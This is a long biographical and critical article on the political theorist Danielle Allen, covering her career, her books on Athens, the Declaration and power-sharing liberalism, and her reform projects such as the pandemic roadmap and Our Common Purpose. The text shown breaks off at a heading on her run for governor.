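# Danielle Allen: her career in classics, political theory, democratic reform and AI policy

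## Education, university posts and newspaper columns

Danielle Allen (born 1971) is an American classicist and political theorist. She holds one of Harvard's University Professorships, the university's highest faculty honor, and directs the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, a research and policy group at the Harvard Kennedy School. "Democracy renovation" is her name for redesigning political institutions and civic education so that citizens have more power and governments respond to them. Her first book was about punishment in ancient Athens. Since then she has written about the Declaration of Independence, race and trust, and the theory of justice. She has also co-chaired a national commission on American democracy and run for governor of Massachusetts. In recent years she has written about AI policy.

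An old idea of equality connects Allen's work on Athens to her work on AI policy. She explained it to Spencer Lenfield in 2016 for a Harvard Magazine profile, *Danielle Allen’s mission to return equality to the heart of American democracy*. The Athenian expression for equality that interested her most was *metechein tês politeias*, "having a share in the constitution". On her account, that political meaning stayed central to the concept until around 1800, when writers such as Benjamin Constant argued that modern people were too busy with commerce and private life to govern. Allen thinks the change was a harmful mistake, because people who have no real share in governing become easy to dominate.

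On that view, a new technology is a constitutional matter whenever it changes who can take part in governing. In her Washington Post column *How social media has undermined our constitutional architecture*, Allen (2022) applied this view to Facebook. James Madison had expected the country's size to protect the young republic, because people with extreme views would struggle to find each other and would have to go through their representatives. Allen wrote that Facebook removed that protection. The column includes no data on polarization, so it is better evidence of how she reasons than of what Facebook did. A column on AI followed in April 2023.

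### Two doctorates

Allen went to Princeton in 1989 planning to study political science. "I never had any intention to be a classicist," she told Lenfield. She was prepared for classics, however, because her father, William Allen, a professor of government in California, had made sure she learned Latin from fourth grade. He ran for the local school board partly to keep Latin on the curriculum.

A course on Athenian democracy changed Allen's plan. It was taught by the ancient historian Josiah Ober, then in his first year in Princeton's classics department. Princeton did not allow double majors at the time, so Ober persuaded her to major in classics and take just as many courses in politics. Athens attracted her partly because one person can read all the surviving evidence, and she thought the skills she sharpened on it would carry over to the much larger and messier politics of the present.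 Ober remembered that they agreed early on that love of the past for its own sake was not enough, for their purposes, to justify a career.

Fifteen years earlier, she had given her college's alumni magazine an account with a different emphasis. *A classicist wins "genius" grant* (Jacobson, 2001) attributes the turning point to the Greek language, whose sound "captivated" her, and to a knee injury that ended her time on the track team and left her free to study. The two accounts are compatible, but Ober's course explains more of her later career, since she went on to hold posts in both fields at once.

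She graduated *summa cum laude* in 1993 with a prize-winning thesis, which had begun with the narrow question of whether the Athenians ever used prison as a punishment. A Marshall Scholarship, which pays for Americans to study in Britain, took her to King's College, Cambridge, where she expanded the thesis into a doctoral dissertation, "A Situation of Punishment: The Politics and Ideology of Athenian Punishment". She received her M.Phil. in 1994 and her Ph.D. in classics in 1996. Jacobson attributed her quick completion of the doctorate, in three years, to her head start from Princeton.

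In 1996 she began a second doctorate at Harvard, in government. She missed Cambridge and found Harvard less welcoming intellectually, and when the University of Chicago offered her an assistant professorship in classics she left, aged 25. She finished the Harvard degree while teaching at Chicago. Harvard conferred it in March 2001, according to *MacArthur Foundation awards 2001 'genius grant' to Allen* (Sanders, 2001), a report in Chicago's university newspaper. Her second dissertation, "Intricate Democracy: Hobbes, Ellison, and Aristotle on Distrust, Rhetoric, and Civic Friendship", discussed the novelist Ralph Ellison alongside two canonical philosophers. She developed it into her 2004 book *Talking to Strangers*.

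### Chicago, the Institute for Advanced Study and Harvard

Allen stayed at Chicago for ten years. She became an associate professor in 2000 and a full professor in 2003, with appointments in classics, political science and the Committee on Social Thought, an interdisciplinary department. From 2004 to 2007 she was dean of the Division of the Humanities, which had about 250 staff and an annual budget of $60 million, according to her *Curriculum Vitae* (Allen, 2022).

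On September 11, 2001, Allen was due to lead a class on Thucydides, the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, and doubted that she should. Her mentor told her that if the old books were any use, this was the time to test it. She taught the class and later wrote that an hour of discussing Thucydides had brought a small group of people out of paralysis and got them asking questions about their own situation. She told the story to that year's new students in the university's Aims of Education address.

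Allen also taught at night. From 2000 she was an instructor in the Odyssey Project, a free year-long course that prepared poor Chicagoans to return to education and gave them child care, transport and books. She told Jacobson that she had learned more from teaching these students than from teaching any others, because they admitted when they were confused. Reading the Declaration of Independence with night students who had jobs and children later gave her the idea for *Our Declaration* (2014).

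Allen next became UPS Foundation Professor in the School of Social Science at the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research center in Princeton, New Jersey. The institute's *Danielle S. Allen* dates her professorship from July 1, 2007 to June 30, 2015. Harvard then hired her as a professor of government and education and as director of the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics.

The center dates from 1986, when it was called the Program in Ethics and the Professions. Derek Bok, Harvard's president, wanted philosophers to talk with people who faced moral questions at work, first within the university and then outside it. Lenfield calls it the first Harvard program to connect the university's separate schools. Allen's predecessor, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, had spent five years there on a research project about institutional corruption. Allen kept the structure but planned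 to change the theme every year or two, beginning with "Diversity, Justice, and Democracy". According to her CV, she closed a structural deficit and doubled the center's budget from $3 million to $6 million. She also moved some of the center's work into policy, most visibly during the Covid-19 pandemic.

In November 2016 Harvard's president, Drew Faust, called Allen to her office and offered her a University Professorship, less than two years after Allen had joined the faculty. *Danielle Allen Rises Through Harvard's Ranks* (Karr, 2017) reports that Allen remembered thinking "What had I done?" when Faust called her in. She took up the chair on January 1, 2017.

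The rank of University Professor is unusual because it belongs to no department, and its holders can teach and do research in any of Harvard's schools. James Bryant Conant, president of Harvard from 1933 to 1953, proposed it in January 1935. He wanted professors with "roving commissions", free of "departmental considerations", a phrase that The Harvard Gazette's *This month in Harvard history* (2004) takes from his memoirs. Harvard University's *University Professorships* page lists 25 names. Allen's chair is named after Conant, and its former holders include the economist Kenneth Arrow and the political philosopher John Rawls. In The Harvard Gazette's *Danielle Allen named University Professor* (2016), she counted Rawls among her heroes. The freedom also had practical value for Allen, who trained as a classicist and already worked in government and education.

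She took public service leave in 2021–22 to run for governor. In 2023 she gave up the Safra directorship, became a professor at the Kennedy School and started the Allen Lab. Her faculty page, Harvard University's *Danielle Allen*, and the January 2025 CV on Harvard's site both date the directorship from 2015 to 2023. The author note in *Our Common Purpose* (Allen, Heintz and Liu, 2026), an essay in the summer 2026 issue of the journal *Dædalus*, still describes her as Safra director, probably because it reuses an old biography.

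### The Washington Post, The Atlantic and The Renovator

Allen's journalism began during the 2007–08 presidential campaign, when she traced the sources of the false story that Barack Obama was a Muslim. She was frustrated that mainstream reporters would not cover the story although it was affecting the polls. The Post ran an article about it in its style pages. She recounts this in her resignation letter to the paper, Allen (2024), and claims that the article "broke open the ban" on covering disinformation. That is a large claim for one article, and she was not neutral, since she also worked as a field organizer for Obama's 2008 campaign. Her CV dates her formal position as contributing columnist from 2015, so accounts of how long she wrote for the paper differ by several years.

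Lenfield, writing during the 2016 primaries, thought Allen stood out among progressive columnists for her generosity toward conservatives. She harshly criticized Donald Trump's candidacy but argued patiently with individual Trump supporters, and in her columns on drug policy and government power she looked for common ground between left and right. Her 2022 column about Facebook fits his description. In it she first sets aside the complaint that the other side's politicians are maddening, then blames a design failure rather than either party.

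Allen had been a conservative. Her father chaired the Commission on Civil Rights during the Reagan years, and she interned at the conservative magazine *National Review*. By her own account, her views began to change in the summer of her junior year at Princeton, when she looked closely at statistics on income inequality in America. For a time she avoided discussing politics with her family: "I needed to establish my independence first, before I could re-engage." Her father's sister, who had run for office in California for the left-wing Peace and Freedom Party, showed her by example how to hold her own in an argument.

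Allen has treated the change as partial. In the acknowledgments to her 2023 book, quoted in Microsoft's *What Old-School Economics Doesn’t Get About Democracy*, she wrote that she had taken a little from her father and a little from her aunt. The mixture included some market, some public sector, civic virtue and "room for experimentalism".

Her column stopped when she went into politics. In December 2020 she announced that she was exploring a run for governor, and told The Harvard Crimson (2020) that she had "always merged" academic work and public service. The following June, the Boston public broadcaster GBH (2021) described her as a columnist until she began exploring the run. She did not stop writing for the Post entirely, however. The Clemente Course, which teaches the humanities to low-income adults, quoted one of her Post opinion pieces in *A Clementine Eyes the Capitol*, its notice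 about the possible run. The Phil Lind Initiative's *The Four Kinds of Truth America Needs to Pursue Reconciliation* summarizes another, on how the country should respond to the attack on the Capitol.

Allen left the governor's race in February 2022. By August 15 of that year her Post byline again read "Contributing columnist", though the exact date of her return is uncertain. In January 2023 she opened a series on repairing American democracy with *America is in a ‘Great Pulling Apart’. Can we pull together?* (Allen, 2023).

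She resigned on October 25, 2024, the day the Post announced that it would no longer endorse presidential candidates. CNN (2024), citing sources close to the matter, reported that the editorial board had drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris and that the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, had stopped it. Bezos called the decision principled but badly timed, and denied any quid pro quo. Robert Kagan, an editor-at-large who also resigned, accused Bezos of protecting his other businesses from Trump.

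Allen objected instead to the paper's statement that it wanted to support readers' ability to make up their own minds. She found this "laughable, and condescending", since a well-reasoned argument doesn't take away anyone's judgment. She cited the last line of Aristotle's *Rhetoric*: "I have spoken, you have heard, now judge." Her letter is persuasive on that point, but she says less about why a newspaper must set its standard of good judgment through endorsements rather than through its other editorials.

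A week later The Atlantic announced that she and Kagan were joining as contributing writers. She still writes for the magazine. She also founded and publishes The Renovator, a Substack newsletter billed as a "civic media platform for those ready to build, not tear down".

### Honors and standing

Allen won her best-known honor, the MacArthur Fellowship or "genius grant," in 2001, when she was 29, though sources disagree about the year. The MacArthur Foundation's *About Danielle's Work* (2001) is dated October 1 of that year, and Sanders reported a month later that she was one of 23 new fellows, each receiving $500,000 over five years to spend as they liked. The Institute for Advanced Study gives the year as 2002, which may reflect the payments, since her own CV lists the fellowship as running from 2002 to 2006. Her Harvard page gives 2021, which looks like a typing error.

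Lenfield also makes a smaller mistake when he writes that the foundation cited *Talking to Strangers*. The book came out in 2004, and the foundation's page mentions it only because someone updated the text in 2005. In 2001 the judges had Allen's first book, her articles and whatever they knew of the work in progress.

In 2020 she won the Library of Congress's Kluge Prize, also worth $500,000, which covers fields that have no Nobel Prize. In 2025 she won the Barry Prize for Distinguished Intellectual Achievement from the American Academy of Sciences and Letters.

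Universities and prize committees on both sides of the Atlantic, most of which had no stake in one another's decisions, have been choosing Allen since she was in her early twenties. This is good evidence of her standing among scholars, but much weaker evidence that anyone outside the universities has acted on her ideas. The Kluge Prize does take influence into account. *Harvard’s Danielle Allen Awarded the $500,000 Kluge Prize From the Library of Congress*, in The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, quotes its wording, which is that the prize is for scholarship that "has shaped public affairs and civil society". According to her CV, governments "at every level" adopted recommendations from the Safra Center's Covid work, and a new Massachusetts administration took up parts of her campaign platform. These are her own descriptions of her results as a director and a candidate, and are best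 checked against the laws and programs themselves.

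## Her scholarship, from Athenian punishment to power-sharing liberalism

In her books, Allen returns to the problem of how people who disagree, and who did not choose one another, can govern together without some ruling the rest. Some of the books approach it through ancient Athens and others through American history, while *Justice by Means of Democracy* (2023) sets out a general theory.

### Punishment and Plato in Athens

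*The World of Prometheus* (2000) grew out of her Cambridge dissertation. Allen asked who did the punishing in Athens, what reasons other citizens accepted and what forms punishment took, whereas earlier scholars had concentrated on courts and procedures. Athens had no public prosecutors, so private citizens brought cases, and large juries of ordinary citizens decided them. Prosecutors usually spoke of their own anger at the defendant, and Allen treated anger as the main accepted ground for punishment.

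She drew on histories, courtroom speeches, plays and philosophy. According to Lenfield, the book ends with Plato and Aristotle, who tried to change how Athenians thought about punishment. Plato supplied words for punishment as correction, and Aristotle examined what it means to deserve punishment. The courtroom speeches are good evidence of what an Athenian could respectably say in public, but weaker evidence of motive, since a prosecutor had reason to claim the feelings that juries approved of.

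In *Why Plato Wrote* (2010), Allen took up the idea that a philosopher can change a society by changing its vocabulary. Plato wrote all his life, even though he attacked writing in the *Phaedrus*. Allen read that attack alongside the *Republic* and worked out how he could have justified his writing. In this account, some symbols lead people toward knowledge and others away from it, so a philosopher has a duty to circulate good ones. Readers who absorb a well-made model can act as if they knew the truth, and may eventually come to know it.

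She then argued that Plato wanted to influence Athenian politics and succeeded. Her evidence is the surviving speeches on how Athens should respond to the rise of Macedon in the fourth century BC. She found technical terms from Plato's teaching in fierce policy debates among Demosthenes, Aeschines and Lycurgus, and concluded that sympathy with Platonism had become grounds for suspicion. She called this a "culture war" and used it to argue against historians who explained Greek culture by its economic and social conditions.

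Lenfield notes that the argument depends at points on tiny historical details. Shared vocabulary can show that politicians used Plato's terms. It is harder to show that the terms came from his writing rather than from conversation in his circle, and harder still to show that they changed any vote.

### Elizabeth Eckford and the costs of democracy

Almost every democratic decision leaves some citizens with less than they wanted. *Talking to Strangers* (2004) is about what the other citizens owe them.

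Allen begins with Elizabeth Eckford, one of nine Black students due to start at the all-white Central High School in Little Rock in September 1957. Three years earlier, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court had ruled segregated public schools unconstitutional. Eckford, who was fifteen, arrived alone and walked through a jeering mob without retaliating. The Arkansas National Guard turned her away.

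Allen reads *Brown* as a new constitutional settlement because it changed what citizenship meant. But Americans had not agreed on how to handle differences, above all racial ones, when some groups had to make large sacrifices for the good of the whole country. Eckford personally bore the burden of a public decision. Allen holds her up as someone who earned trust by sacrifice, staying calm and determined in front of people who had abandoned ordinary civility.

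Allen draws a general argument from the example. Democracy cannot avoid imposing losses, but citizens can acknowledge them, make up for them and ensure that they do not always fall on the same people. Once who loses becomes a settled pattern, political equality "has come undone", as Allen later wrote in *Justice by Means of Democracy* (2023). By political equality she means that every citizen has a real share in collective decisions. She borrowed the idea of friendship based on usefulness from Aristotle. Citizens need not love each other, but their joint project goes better when they can assume one another's good faith. They build that trust through rhetoric, which Allen regards as a good thing.

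Skeptics asked about people who enjoy dominating others, or who profit from other groups' weakness, and whom no reasoning will change. Little Rock itself supports their objection, since nobody persuaded the mob and the nine students were able to attend school only after President Eisenhower sent in federal troops.

Allen defended the book when Lenfield raised the objection in 2016. She said a free society cannot force people to speak respectfully, but citizens can challenge offensive behavior firmly without becoming untrustworthy themselves. She also relied somewhat less on persuasion and more on institutions. She argued that the more a society's institutions help people form "bridging ties" across lines of difference, the more equal its outcomes in health, work and education are likely to be. This is a better answer than friendship alone, because it does not depend on the goodwill of bigots,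 but it leaves open who will build such institutions when the people who gain from domination can block them.

Schoolteachers were one of the largest audiences for *Talking to Strangers*, and their interest drew Allen into the philosophy of education. In *Education and Equality* (2016) she argued that societies can best judge how schools affect incomes and social mobility if they first treat education as a means to full human development. *Cuz* (2017), about her cousin Michael, deals with the American war on drugs. She later cited the drug war as a case where government rules and people's unplanned responses to them reinforce each other and sustain a bad outcome.

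### Equality in the Declaration of Independence

*Our Declaration* (2014) is a line-by-line commentary on a text of 1,337 words, in a form that classicists normally use for Greek and Latin authors. Allen's argument about equality runs as follows:

1. To call two things equal is to say that they have the same degree of some particular quality. They need not be identical.
2. When the Declaration calls all men equal, the quality is the ability to judge what makes oneself happy.
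3. People set up governments to secure their rights, including the pursuit of happiness. Government is therefore a means to an end that everyone is equally qualified to judge.
4. So no one may decide for everybody else whether a government is doing its job. The people together may keep it, alter it or abolish it.

Allen denies that liberty and equality conflict, although she says students routinely tell her that they do. In her view, if some people may judge on behalf of the rest, the rest are not free. History News Network's *Review of Danielle Allen's "Our Declaration"* quotes the claim in her opening sentence that "we cannot have freedom without equality".

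The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. People may know best what would make them happy without knowing which tax system or constitution would help them get it. The political philosopher John Rawls described a version of this worry when he explained John Stuart Mill's proposal to give some citizens more votes than others. In his example, passengers let a ship's captain steer because the captain knows more and also wants to arrive safely. Allen replies in her 2023 book that experts matter, but that everyone notices something others miss, and that a public that pools what it knows can decide better than a closed group of experts. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how groups perform, which the Declaration cannot prove.

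Reviewers in magazines as politically far apart as *Dissent* and *National Review* praised the book. Princeton chose it as the summer reading for its class of 2020, according to Public Discourse. The political scientist Diana Schaub reviewed it in the conservative *Claremont Review of Books*, where Allen and Schaub then debated the questions it raised. Allen called Schaub a careful reader who "gets a lot right".

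*A Gospel of Egalitarianism*, a review in Law & Liberty, is more hostile, attacking both Allen's later book and her use of the founding. It argues that Allen passes off a modern ideal of full inclusion as the natural fulfillment of the American story. She has a partial defense, since she openly faults the founders for believing they could secure rights for everyone while giving power only to some. Her reading shows what follows from the Declaration's principle, but not that its signers wanted equal power for women, enslaved people or white men without property.

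The same reviewer accuses her of sacrificing freedom of association to equality. Allen's later writing complicates *Our Declaration*, since by 2023 she accepted that freedom to choose our associates "simply is freedom to discriminate". Even if liberty in general rests on equality, particular liberties produce inequalities, and much of her theory of justice is an attempt to deal with that.

### Rawls and the liberties that may not be traded

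Allen calls her theory power-sharing liberalism. It holds that a just society must protect positive liberties as firmly as negative ones. Positive liberties are rights to take part in governing, such as voting and running for office. Negative liberties protect people from interference and include freedom of conscience, freedom of expression and property rights.

Her main target is Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked what rules people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. He argued for equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity and the "difference principle", which permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Allen thinks policymakers took mainly the difference principle from him, combined it with economists' interest in growth, and focused on how to divide income while no longer asking who held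 power. Her example is the World Bank, which in the late twentieth century attached standard conditions to its loans regardless of the borrowing country's institutions.

She blames Rawls as well as his followers. He put the right to vote and hold office on his list of basic liberties, and in *Political Liberalism* he wrote that the two kinds of liberty have "equal weight". But he also allowed that historical conditions might justify less political liberty, though never the loss of liberty of conscience. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* he wrote that where a society cannot yet realize all the liberties, "the more central ones should be realized first". Allen takes those to be the negative liberties. She judges a theory's priorities by which liberties it protects when some must be given up.

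The passages do support a ranking, but she concedes that the remark about "more central" liberties is a throwaway. Rawls also wanted citizens' political liberties to have "fair value", so that wealth would not decide who had influence. Her case is stronger against the policy tradition than against Rawls himself. Davenport (2024), in a review also titled *Justice by Means of Democracy*, notes that Jürgen Habermas and Elizabeth Anderson, among others, had made similar complaints.

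Allen argues that a government may not trade political rights for welfare, even if most people would end up richer. In her view, human beings flourish by directing their own lives. Everyone lives under laws and customs that limit what they can do, so people can direct their own lives only if they help make those laws and customs. Political participation is therefore part of autonomy, as well as a tool for protecting it. A benevolent ruler who kept everyone comfortable and left them alone would still deprive them of the participation they need.

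Allen argues that Rawls could treat politics as one pursuit among many because he imagined a state that favored no particular way of life. She thinks no such state exists, and cites disputes over abortion, vaccine mandates and the veil in France. In her view, a government looks neutral mainly to people who share its officials' culture.

She adds that each set of liberties depends on the other. Religious dissenters in seventeenth-century England met both to worship and to challenge the king's authority, so freedom of association protected their political power as well as their consciences.

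Allen calls both negative and positive liberties "non-sacrificeable", but she accepts that they can conflict tragically. She asks officials to look first for a policy that protects both, and to consider a trade-off only when they have run out of alternatives. They must then decide case by case, without a rule that negative liberties always take priority.

Political equality, in her account, has at least five parts:

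- freedom from domination, meaning that nobody holds arbitrary power over you, even power they choose not to use
- equal access to the institutions that make decisions
- ways of combining expert knowledge with what ordinary people know
- reciprocity, including redress for grievances and a fair circulation of losses
- shared ownership of political institutions, which she thinks rules out private prisons and partisan control of redistricting

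The idea of domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Allen illustrates it with Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Nora's husband lets her do much as she likes, but she is still dominated because her liberty depends on his goodwill.

### Difference without domination

Protecting freedom creates a problem for equality. People who are free to choose their friends, spouses and business partners tend to choose people like themselves. They form groups whose members pass jobs and other opportunities to one another. Even without hostility to outsiders, some groups can end up controlling others. Allen's standard for a diverse society, difference without domination, is that social differences must not give any group arbitrary power over another.

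In practice this means looking for patterns of difference, asking whether each one arises from domination or supports it, and changing the rules where it does. Segregation in the American South clearly fails this test. It shut Black citizens out of power and determined how the gains of the mid-century economic boom were shared, though its defenders appealed to freedom of association.

Her most useful example is a smaller one, the "Mrs. Murphy" exception to the federal Fair Housing Act. The Act forbids landlords to discriminate but exempts an owner who lives in a building with no more than four units, so Mrs. Murphy may rent only to fellow Irish Americans. Allen reads the exception as a judgment that discrimination on this scale does not amount to systematic domination. Her principle therefore allows some discrimination, although *Law & Liberty* claims that the principle and discrimination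 "cannot coexist". Whether four units is the right limit depends on facts about housing markets, and Allen offers no measurement.

She develops a separate ideal for each area of life. Politics should be participatory and keep any one faction from taking control. Civil society should be "connected", with housing, transport and zoning policies that bring different groups into regular contact. Immigrants should have a political voice through several overlapping memberships, an ideal she calls "polypolitanism". The economy should give people the means and the time to act as citizens. In a 2023 Harvard Gazette interview, she described a "work-life-civic balance", supported by affordable health care, cheap housing and energy, and good jobs.

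### What reviewers made of the theory

Many reviewers admired the book. Levi, in *And Democracy for All*, recommended it as a way to move from polarized identities to a more connected society, and The Dispatch's *Justice by Association* noted Allen's impatience with abstractions that ignore real conditions. Front Porch Republic's *Liberalism, Postliberalism, and Localism* (2023) described it as an attempt to rescue liberalism from critics such as Patrick Deneen, and said that at times "she almost succeeds".

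The political theorist Clarissa Hayward (2023) raises the deepest objection in another review titled *Justice by Means of Democracy*. She finds Allen's picture of human flourishing plausible but doubts that anyone can show it to be better than its rivals. Some people, including members of Hayward's family, find politics so draining that they do better when they turn to art, faith or study. Allen anticipates part of this objection in her book, where she writes that political equality helps to secure all the other goods and so does not compete with them. That supports everyone's right to a share in power, but it does much less to show that a person who never uses the share is missing out. Davenport raises the related question of whether citizens may hand most of their share to others to save themselves the work.

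The left-wing criticism is about the workplace. Allen supports "stakeholder capitalism", in which owners keep much of the control while unions and the state check them. Max Foley-Keene, writing in Commonweal, objects that people learn to govern by governing, and that most spend their days at work. To support democracy in industry, he quotes W. E. B. Du Bois, whom Allen also relies on. If citizens need free time to acquire civic skills, but need those skills to win free time, reform has no obvious place to start. This is a serious gap in a theory about sharing power, since a boss's power over workers is a standard case of domination.

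A reviewer in the right-leaning *Law & Liberty* asks whether a majority vote to restrict abortion is an exercise of public autonomy or a violation of private autonomy. Allen's framework gives officials a way to approach the question but doesn't answer it. The reviewer also cites figures from Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone* showing that between 1970 and 1997, membership of some single-sex religious and youth organizations fell by 5 to 18 percent, while groups such as the Rotary Club, which had to admit women, lost far more. The comparison is suggestive at most, because these organizations differed in many other ways.

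*Justice by Means of the Administrative State*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, accepts Allen's principles but calls her reliance on healthy legislatures an "unlikely hope". It proposes putting the theory into practice mainly through regulatory agencies. That would be faster, but it is hard to reconcile with Allen's warning about experts who are too insulated from democratic control.

Davenport also wants clearer principles on merit and on the distribution of wealth. He calls Allen's main immigration proposal, which would let civil society organizations sponsor immigrants as Canada does, "inadequate". He argues that the recent backlash has more to do with irregular migration and asylum claims, and that rich groups could use sponsorship to bring in more of their own.

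### The Sussex Declaration and *Radical Duke*

As part of her work on the Declaration, Allen tried to track down every early copy and found a rare parchment version in Sussex, England, that scholars had overlooked. According to Harvard Gazette's *How somewhat obscure English duke helped stoke American revolutionary ambitions* (2026), the hunt led her to Charles Lennox, third Duke of Richmond, who supported Thomas Paine and other radicals. In *Radical Duke* (2026) she argues that the Age of Revolution began in Britain, before the American and French revolutions. According to Apple Books' *Radical Duke* page, she also draws on archives and computational tools to make two bolder claims. She says who wrote the Junius letters, a famous series of anonymous attacks on the British government, and argues that Paine cowrote an unknown first book in 1771. *Publishers Weekly* called the biography "significant"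 and "incisive" in a starred review quoted in BookBrowse's *Book Summary and Reviews of Radical Duke by Danielle Allen*. Specialists in eighteenth-century authorship are better placed than trade reviewers to judge the attributions.

### Where the arguments need evidence

Close reading can establish what a text means and what its author is committed to. Allen uses it well to examine the logic of the Declaration and the inconsistency in Rawls. Normative argument can show that anyone who values private autonomy also has reason to value a share in power, but neither method can show that a policy will work.

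Several of her central claims are causal. She suggests that a blind spot in liberal theory left policymakers unprepared for the 2008 crash, Brexit and Donald Trump's election. That is possible, but many people who were not influenced by Rawls were also surprised. She also attributes organized labor's loss of political power in the United States to about eleven million undocumented immigrants being unable to vote, and treats that loss as a main cause of inequality. Supporting this would require separating the effect of immigration from those of trade, automation and changes in labor law.

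Allen's most important claim is that ties across social groups reduce domination. She cites research linking more connected societies to more equal outcomes, but equality may also make it easier for people to connect. A convincing test would follow similar towns before and after a change in housing or transport policy, and would measure who gained influence over local decisions as well as who made new friends. Allen's own method calls for such tests, since she describes herself as a pragmatist and offers her theory as "a hypothesis about the pathway to human well-being". It would count against her theory if neighbors in mixed-income housing got to know one another but the same families still ran the town.

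## Commissions, the Allen Lab and election campaigns

Allen has run practical projects alongside her books since her years in Chicago, beginning with projects about teaching. At the University of Chicago she founded the Civic Knowledge Project, which connected the humanities division with the South Side neighborhoods around the campus. She was later lead author of the Roadmap to Educating for American Democracy (2021), a national framework for teaching history and civics in schools, funded by the National Endowment for the Humanities and the US Department of Education.

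In their summer 2026 *Dædalus* essay, Allen and colleagues report that twenty-eight states have policies aligned with the roadmap. They also report that schools or partners such as museums are running pilots in thirty-nine states, with hundreds of thousands of students. Allen and her colleagues promote the roadmap, and their figures measure adoption rather than learning. A state may also have written an "aligned" policy for reasons unrelated to the roadmap.

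### The pandemic roadmap

In April 2020, when much of the country was under stay-at-home orders, Allen led a team of twenty-two authors who wanted to replace those orders with mass testing. *Roadmap to Pandemic Resilience* (Allen, Block and colleagues, 2020) proposed that health workers test everyone with symptoms or likely exposure, trace their contacts and test those contacts even if they felt well. Anyone who tested positive would isolate, with job protection, material support and health care. The main break with standard practice was that contacts who tested negative would take repeat tests but would not have to quarantine.

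The plan needed 5 million tests a day by early June and 20 million by late July. In the first half of April the country was averaging 143,000 a day, according to The Rockefeller Foundation (2020), so the first target meant a 35-fold increase in about seven weeks. The foundation supported the roadmap's release, but its own plan aimed for 30 million tests a week in the long run, or about 4.3 million a day. The roadmap estimated its cost at $50 billion to $300 billion over two years and the cost of collective quarantine at $100 billion to $350 billion a month. The United States fell far short of 5 million tests a day that June, so it is not known whether the plan would have worked.

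Harvard University's page on Allen makes a different claim, that the project's policies "were adopted in federal legislation and a presidential executive order". A biography published by More Perfect, a network of democracy organizations, attributes the order to Joe Biden. It is almost certainly *Executive Order 13996* (Biden, 2021), which he signed on his second day in office to establish a COVID-19 Pandemic Testing Board. Allen's team had recommended a federal "Pandemic Testing Board" nine months earlier. The shared name is good evidence that the team's idea reached the White House, but it doesn't show how.

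Allen's team wanted a board with "strong but narrow powers" to secure the supply of tests, a more ambitious plan than the interagency board Biden created. In *Budgetary Impact Analysis for Executive Order*, acting budget director Fairweather (2021) expected Biden's order to have a "de minimis" effect on federal costs. In April 2024, the White House's *Executive Order on COVID-19 and Public Health Preparedness and Response* (2024) moved the Covid coordinator's duties under Biden's order to another office. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Executive Order 13996*. Neither biography names the federal legislation, so that half of the claim remains unsupported.

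### Our Common Purpose

Allen's broadest reform program came out of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. From 2018 she chaired its Commission on the Practice of Democratic Citizenship with Stephen Heintz of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and Eric Liu of Citizen University. The commission had thirty-five members from across the political spectrum and held fifty listening sessions around the country.

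At one of them, in Ellsworth, Maine, a participant remarked that the worse the system works, the less effort people will put into it. The chairs built their diagnosis on that remark. In their view, unresponsive institutions discourage people from taking part, people who take part less get less practice at compromise, and a weaker civic culture then leads to worse decisions by the institutions. They argued that reformers have to work on political institutions, civil society and civic culture at the same time to reverse the cycle.

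The commission published its report, *Our Common Purpose*, on June 11, 2020, a date given in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Summer 2020 Bulletin* (2020). It contains thirty-one recommendations under six strategies. The commission rejected any proposal that lacked support from both left and right, but it gave no single member a veto, and members approved the whole set unanimously even where they had doubts about a part. The main proposals included:

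- a larger House of Representatives
- eighteen-year terms for Supreme Court justices
- ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates and ballots for eliminated candidates pass to the voters' next choices
- House districts with several members each, so that political and racial minorities within a district can also win seats
- independent citizen commissions to draw district boundaries in every state
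- a Trust for Civic Life to fund local civic organizations

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences wanted the work to help the United States become "a more resilient democracy by 2026", the country's 250th anniversary. It set no measure of resilience, so nobody can say precisely whether the target was met. The chairs report "remarkable advances" on all six strategies, but these vary greatly in substance. The Trust for Civic Life is distributing $50 million in rural America. The chairs also cite bills introduced in Congress on the size of the House and public discussion of the Supreme Court, but neither institution has changed.

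They also cite ranked-choice voting in several states and localities. In her introduction to The Renovator, Allen names Maine, Alaska and New York City and credits a wider "ecosystem" of reformers. That credit is appropriate because voters in Maine and New York City had approved the system before the commission reported.

The chairs invited criticism in the same issue of *Dædalus*. By their summary, Lisa García Bedolla found that the voting reforms create the right incentives but will not bring in people now left out unless someone also invites them to participate. Ethan Zuckerman gave a bleak account of journalism and social media. The chairs write that the protections of the Voting Rights Act have been "disassembled", and they now expect to continue the work until at least 2041.

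### The Allen Lab

Before the lab, Allen ran a Democracy Renovation Project at the Kennedy School's Ash Center, which studies democratic governance. At the same time, she ran the Democratic Knowledge Project, her work on civic education. She seems to have created the lab by expanding and renaming this work. The Harvard Crimson (2023) was calling her the lab's director by November of its first year.

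Allen directs the small Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation with an associate director for technology and democracy, Sarah Hubbard, and a coordinator, Ryan Pell. Visiting fellows and student researchers do much of the remaining work. The lab states two premises on its website. One is that democracy is a standard for designing and judging all public policy, rather than a policy area of its own. The other is the commission's cycle, in which institutions and civic culture strengthen or weaken each other.

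In March 2025 the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation* (2025) listed four lines of work: economic policies based on power-sharing liberalism, technology, civic education and "governance mechanisms". The governance work takes its agenda from *Our Common Purpose* and looks for ways around problems that remain unsolved because of democratic failures. In Massachusetts the lab has surveyed the state's digital tools for civic life and is building OpenBook, which makes town budgets easier to inspect. The lab's published record consists mostly of frameworks, workshops and papers. A better measure of its first premise would be whether residents use OpenBook to change a budget.

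Allen also co-directs Harvard Impact Labs, a two-year pilot that helps social scientists work with governments and nonprofits. The Harvard Crimson reported that the program would award two or three start-up grants of $500,000 and that its funding might not last beyond the pilot.

### The run for governor

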